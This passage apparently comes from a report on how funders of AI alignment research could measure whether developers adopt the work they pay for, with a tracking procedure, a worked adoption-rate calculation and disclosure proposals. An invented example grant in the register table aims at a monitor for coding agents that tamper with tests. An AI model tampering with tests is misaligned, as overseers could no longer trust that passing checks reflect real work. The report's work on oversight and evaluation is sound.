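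Open-weight models are still good enough for much of the early work. Anthropic uses them for all the projects in its fellowship programme, which produced both experiments with automated researchers, and very few published safety results depend on a frontier model. Testing whether a method works on a production model comes later and is harder. The April method failed this test, which only Anthropic could have run. Outsiders who can arrange such a test before they start are much more likely to see their method used, and to learn early if it does not work.

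## How funders could measure adoption

Unlike the researchers who traced the origins of missiles and medical treatments, funders have a complete list of the projects they paid for, including those that led to nothing. A funder that recorded what became of each project could calculate an adoption rate for its grants. None of the main funders of alignment research appears to publish such a rate.

### What funders publish

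Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that its grants for technical AI safety grew from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The letter describes mainly the organisation's successes. One is MATS, a research training programme that received a first grant of $250,000 in 2019 and reports that over 80% of its alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security. That is a good result for a training programme, but it does not show whether developers used anything the alumni produced.

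Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the organisation expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026 to technical AI safety, security and field-building. The organisation treats this amount as a proxy for how many promising opportunities it is finding, so the figure measures research inputs rather than outputs.

Coefficient Giving's staff have private information about grantees' impacts, according to a recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. They also make forecasts about grants, such as a 70% chance that a grantee will reach a milestone within a year. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, counted 2,850 of these forecasts across all the organisation's causes. Of the 1,345 that had come due, staff had scored 743 as true or false, and 487 were overdue for scoring. The person who made a forecast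 usually scored it too.

The organisation could quite easily add adoption forecasts to this system. It could also publish them, as GiveWell (2024) does with its own forecasts on its grant pages.

The Alignment Project chose its first 60 grants from more than 800 applications. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* names the recipients and describes three of the projects, but the grants are too recent to expect much adoption. The UK technology department's (DSIT's) standard contract for funded projects requires researchers to report monthly against agreed milestones and includes a space for long-term outcomes. However, researchers have to monitor their project only during the funding period, and most adoption would come later.

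The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants, many of them to individuals. EA Funds, which ran it, counts more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. The fund used to publish reports on what it had paid for. *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations*, by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, covers 11 months, during which 25 grantees asked for anonymity and another 13 asked the fund not to report on their grants at all. By 2026 the fund had not published a report of this kind for a long time, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of who funds the field. The fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains why it is now closing and what will happen to the remaining money, but does not review how the grants turned out.

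The closest thing to such a review is *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* by Sempere (2021), an outsider who searched online for the results of 23 grants at least two years after the fund made them. Eleven had done at least as well as expected, six had not, and six had left too little information to judge, so the success rate could be anywhere from 48% to 74%. Some grantees who seemed to have produced nothing turned out to have unpublished work. Sempere kept most individual verdicts private, partly because a bad public review could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk.

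EA Funds is replacing the fund with a Transformative AI Fund, which plans quarterly reports that include an assessment of impact. The first is due before the end of 2026.

Schmidt Sciences, a science foundation, made 27 AI safety grants worth about $10 million in 2025, according to the bulletin. Its first impact report, the *2025 Impact Report*, tells grantees' stories and describes itself as "not a comprehensive accounting". The foundation's 2026 call for proposals is more promising because it penalizes applicants who do not explain what people would learn from a failure. If the foundation later published those lessons, it would have a better record of failures than most funders have.

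### A procedure for tracking grants

A funder could build a usable record in five steps:

1. Before the first payment, the funder registers who is meant to use the result and by which route.
2. Once a year, someone searches system cards, papers and company statements and records each grant's adoption level.
3. An interviewer asks developers' staff, in confidence, which outside research they have used.
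4. Two people separately judge whether each use really came from the grant.
5. The funder picks some released safeguards at random and traces them backwards, to find uses that the yearly search missed.

The register prevents people from redefining success once they know the result. An entry for an invented grant might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result sought | A monitor that notices when a coding agent tampers with tests |
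| Intended user | The team that watches internal agents at a named developer |
| Route | Runtime safeguards |
| Evidence for level 2 | The developer confirms a trial on its own model |
| Evidence for level 3 | A system card or interview confirms use on a deployed system |
| Forecast | 20% chance of level 3 within three years |
| Lesson if it fails | Whether monitors built on small models work on large ones |

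The yearly search should also record unintended uses, because a grant can succeed through them. Half of the extra patents that came from NIH funding were for a different disease from the one the grant addressed. The search should use separate codes for "not used" and "no evidence found", since Sempere's six unclear grants could have been either.

Funders also have to keep looking for adoption after a grant ends. For up to seven years after a grant agreement ends, DSIT can already audit how the recipient spent the money, so a short yearly question about results over the same period would add little work. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which helps fund the Alignment Project, has a precedent. Its *Schedule 1*, a set of grant terms, refers to researchers reporting their outcomes through an online system called Researchfish.

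Interviews can reveal uses of research that a company has never announced. The interviewer should first ask which outside work influenced a safeguard and only then show the list of grants, because people who recognise a name may overstate its importance. Ideally, the interviewer should not award grants, because an employee who hopes to start a non-profit may not want to tell a possible funder that its grantees' work was useless.

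Attribution is hard to judge. Schneider, Woodworth and colleagues (2023), in *Distinguishing between translational science and translational research in CTSA pilot studies*, asked administrators of American medical research programmes to classify 26 funded projects. At least three people coded each project, and nobody coded one they had submitted. Eight experts then sorted the projects into two types, and at least seven of the eight agreed on only 12 of the 26. The study was not about attribution, but a funder asking how much a grant contributed to a safeguard should also expect plenty of disagreement.

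Two coders are a reasonable minimum, with a third to settle disputes. The funder should report how often the first two agreed, using Cohen's kappa to correct for chance.

Funders can use the backward traces in the fifth step to estimate roughly how much the yearly search misses. Suppose the traces find four safeguards that used a grantee's work, and the search had already found three of them. This suggests that the search catches about three-quarters of uses, so six recorded adoptions would suggest a true number of about eight. This works only if the two methods are independent. If both rely on system cards, both will miss any uses the cards leave out, and the estimate of eight will be too low.

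This work doesn't have to take much staff time. If two coders each spend two hours per grant each year, 40 grants take 160 hours, or about a month of one person's time. Coefficient Giving made more than 200 technical AI safety grants in 2025 and describes staff time as its main constraint, so it might prefer to track a random sample of its grants.

### A worked example with 40 grants

Suppose a funder has made 40 grants at different times over the past three years, and counts a grant as adopted once its result reaches level 3. One grant is adopted in its first year, two in their second and three in their third, so the simple adoption rate is 6 ÷ 40, or 15%.

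This rate underestimates adoption within three years because many of the grants are less than three years old. Ten have been observed for only one year and nine more for only two, so they might still be adopted. Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients join a trial late, and they handle it by calculating each year's rate from only the patients they were still observing.

| Year after the grant | Grants under observation | Adopted that year | Too recent to follow further | Share not adopted that year |
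|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1 | 10 | 39/40 |
| 2 | 29 | 2 | 9 | 27/29 |
| 3 | 18 | 3 | – | 15/18 |

The chance that a grant remains unadopted for all three years is the product of the last column, and the adoption rate is the rest:

1 − (39/40) × (27/29) × (15/18) = 1 − 0.756 ≈ 24%

A funder that drops the 19 recent grants and reports 6 ÷ 21, or 29%, will overstate adoption. Some of the six adoptions may also come from recent grants, so this method could count recent successes while leaving out the recent grants that have not succeeded yet.

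The 24% depends heavily on the third year, when only 18 grants were left. With one fewer adoption that year, the estimate would be 19%. A standard 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 48%, so a funder could not use these data to show that it had done better than one with a rate of 15%.

The method also assumes that recent grants will do about as well as older ones. This could easily be wrong if the funder has moved from post-training to theory, or has started approving grants much faster. Coefficient Giving, for example, recently approved an initial $10 million for a new institute 12 days after the first conversation. Unlike a grant that leaves observation because it is new, one that leaves because the researcher has stopped answering emails may well have failed, so the funder should keep looking for evidence about it instead of removing it.

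### Allowing for what would have happened anyway

The coders then estimate the chance that each of the six adoptions would have happened anyway. Suppose their estimates are 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The adoption rated 0.9 might involve a cheaper training method that two other teams were also working on, and the one rated 0.2 might involve a test for a behaviour that no developer had thought to look for. The estimates add up to 3.5, so an estimated 6 − 3.5 = 2.5 adoptions were counterfactual, or about 6% of the 40 grants.

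| Change to all six estimates | Counterfactual adoptions |
|---|---|
| 0.2 lower | 3.7 |
| 0.1 lower | 3.1 |
| No change | 2.5 |
| 0.1 higher | 1.9 |
| 0.2 higher, up to a maximum of 1 | 1.4 |

Fairly small changes in opinion therefore move the answer from 1.4 to 3.7. Nobody can check these guesses afterwards, and people are not very good even at forecasts they can check. Prieto measured Coefficient Giving's forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). The staff scored 0.217, where a perfect forecaster scores 0 and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Careful coders might do better, since most of the staff had spent only seconds or minutes on each forecast. Even so, it would be a mistake to report 2.5 without the range around it.

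The coders also need a precise question. "Would this have happened anyway?" could mean without the research or without the grant. Suppose there was a 50% chance that another funder would have paid for the project and, if nobody had, a 60% chance that another team would have produced the same result. The probability that the grant made a difference is then 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the probability that the result would have happened without it is 0.8. The question should also include a time limit, such as "within two years", because adoption counts as counterfactual if the grant made it happen sooner. A better question is how much later adoption would have happened, though this is harder to answer.

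Shared funding can also lead to double counting. The Alignment Project has more than a dozen backers, and each could claim the same adoption. The Potomac Institute listed the failure to credit sponsors among the factors that affected DARPA's transition record. Funders can avoid most double counting by publishing the names of adopted projects and their other funders.

Funders could estimate the effect of their grants more convincingly with a comparison group than by guessing. The Alignment Project shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60, so it could also track whether developers adopt work from the other 41. If developers adopted work from 15% of the funded group and 10% of the rest, the grants probably made less difference than the 15% alone suggests. The groups would differ in other ways, because the reviewers presumably chose the stronger proposals and some rejected teams will have found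 money elsewhere. Comparing only proposals near the cut-off would help, as it did in the NIH study, but one round has too few of them. The UK AI Security Institute says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, so the Alignment Project would have to pool its data with other funders or wait for several rounds.

### What happens when adoption becomes a target

Measuring adoption is fairly harmless until money depends on the result. Researchers and grantmakers then have a reason to raise the number, including in ways that don't improve safety.

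The easiest way to raise a simple count of adoptions is to fund safe projects, which often need the grant least. In the example, three adoptions had an estimated probability of 0.8 or 0.9 of happening without the grant. They make up half of the simple count but only a fifth of the counterfactual one (0.5 of 2.5). A grantmaker whose bonus depended on the simple count would look for more grants like those three.

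Claims of adoption would also become less reliable. A test can reach level 3 without affecting any decision, so a researcher could meet the target by persuading a friend at a company to run a weak test before a release. A team could also claim credit when a developer was already using a similar method, as Anthropic was before the work on alignment pretraining came out. Checking the dates would expose such a claim.

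Measuring adoption this way would penalize theory most, because every grant in the example has at most three years to succeed. Activation probes took about nine years to be adopted, so a grant for the original research would have counted as a failure. Negative results would also score badly, because nobody adopts the finding that a method doesn't work. Yet a paper that persuades a developer to abandon a useless monitor may improve safety more than one that adds a slightly better monitor.

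DSIT's contract allows the department to suspend payments or demand its money back if a researcher makes too little progress towards the agreed measures. That may be reasonable for milestones such as finishing an experiment, but it would be unfair for adoption, which depends on a company's decisions.

Some funders would object to an adoption rate on other grounds. EA Funds expects most of its new fund's grants to return little or nothing, with an occasional big success making up for the rest. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* argues that because giving works this way, "looking at a few successes can prove the value of our program". Manifund's example is $143,000 that helped start the research group Timaeus, which later merged with Resolution, a new organisation that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving.

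Manifund is partly right, since one big success can justify a whole programme, as the internet may have done for DARPA. But a large grant from another funder shows that the other funder was impressed, and nobody will know for some time what developers do with Resolution's research. Manifund would also have to publish its failures as well as its successes to show whether it chooses better than someone picking applications at random.

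Several remedies would reduce these problems:

- **Judge portfolios, not people.** A funder can publish the rate for 40 grants without publishing a verdict on each researcher, and can keep adoption out of decisions about renewal. This also meets Sempere's concern about public criticism of individuals.
- **Use other measures for basic work.** Reviewers could ask after three years whether the project answered its question, whether another team reproduced the result, and whether later research depended on it or merely cited it.
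- **Count negative results.** A documented decision to drop a method, or not to start using it, should appear in the record next to the adoptions.
- **Exempt a fixed share of the money.** A funder might set aside 30% for research that it will never judge by adoption.

The funder has to decide which grants are exempt before it knows the results, or it could relabel failures as basic research. In the example, moving ten unadopted grants into the exempt group afterwards would raise the simple rate from 15% to 20% (6 of 30), even though what developers used hadn't changed.

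Publishing several measures together also helps, because manipulating all of them at once is harder. The Potomac Institute followed 18 DARPA programmes from their start in 1991 and concluded that no single number could describe the agency's record. It looked at the number and rate of transitions, the quality of the products and the conditions that affected them. For alignment grants, a similar mixture would be the adoption rate, the counterfactual range and a short account of the largest successes.

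### What developers could disclose

Funders depend on what developers are willing to reveal. The most useful disclosure would be a short table in each system card listing the main alignment methods used in the model's training, safeguards and tests, and the research behind each one. Developers already publish much of this information, but it is scattered across papers and blog posts, and outsiders have to guess where a method came from.

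The table should also say which methods the developer has stopped using since the previous model, because otherwise readers often can't tell level 3 from level 4. For tests, the most useful addition would be a sentence on what the developer changed because of the result. Without that, a test that led to months of retraining looks the same as one that everybody ignored.

It would also help to know which methods developers tried and rejected, and why. A monitor that costs too much to run needs different follow-up research from one that misses most attacks. Developers may not want to publish this information, but they could share it privately with the researchers. That would take little time and might save another group from repeating the work.

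Developers have good reasons to keep some details secret, such as protecting filters from attackers and training recipes from competitors. These reasons apply only weakly to disclosing that a company uses a particular published method. Where they do justify secrecy, delaying disclosure by a year would often be enough, because developers replace their models so quickly. The new disclosure laws focus on safety frameworks and incidents, so for now developers would have to volunteer a list of the research they use.

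Several developers help pay for the Alignment Project, including OpenAI, which contributed £5.6 million, so the project could ask each of them to confirm once a year which of the 60 funded projects it had tried or used. DSIT's contract already lets the department share confidential information with a consultant who agrees to protect it, so an independent person could collect the answers and publish only the totals. The evaluators now working inside some developers could also do this if their agreements allowed it.

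Publishing only totals does not always keep each company's answer confidential. If only two developers take part, each can subtract its own number from the total to learn the other's. With so few frontier developers, the person collecting the answers may have to combine several years or publish a range. Readers would then have to trust that person's judgement about what counted as use, because the evidence would stay confidential.
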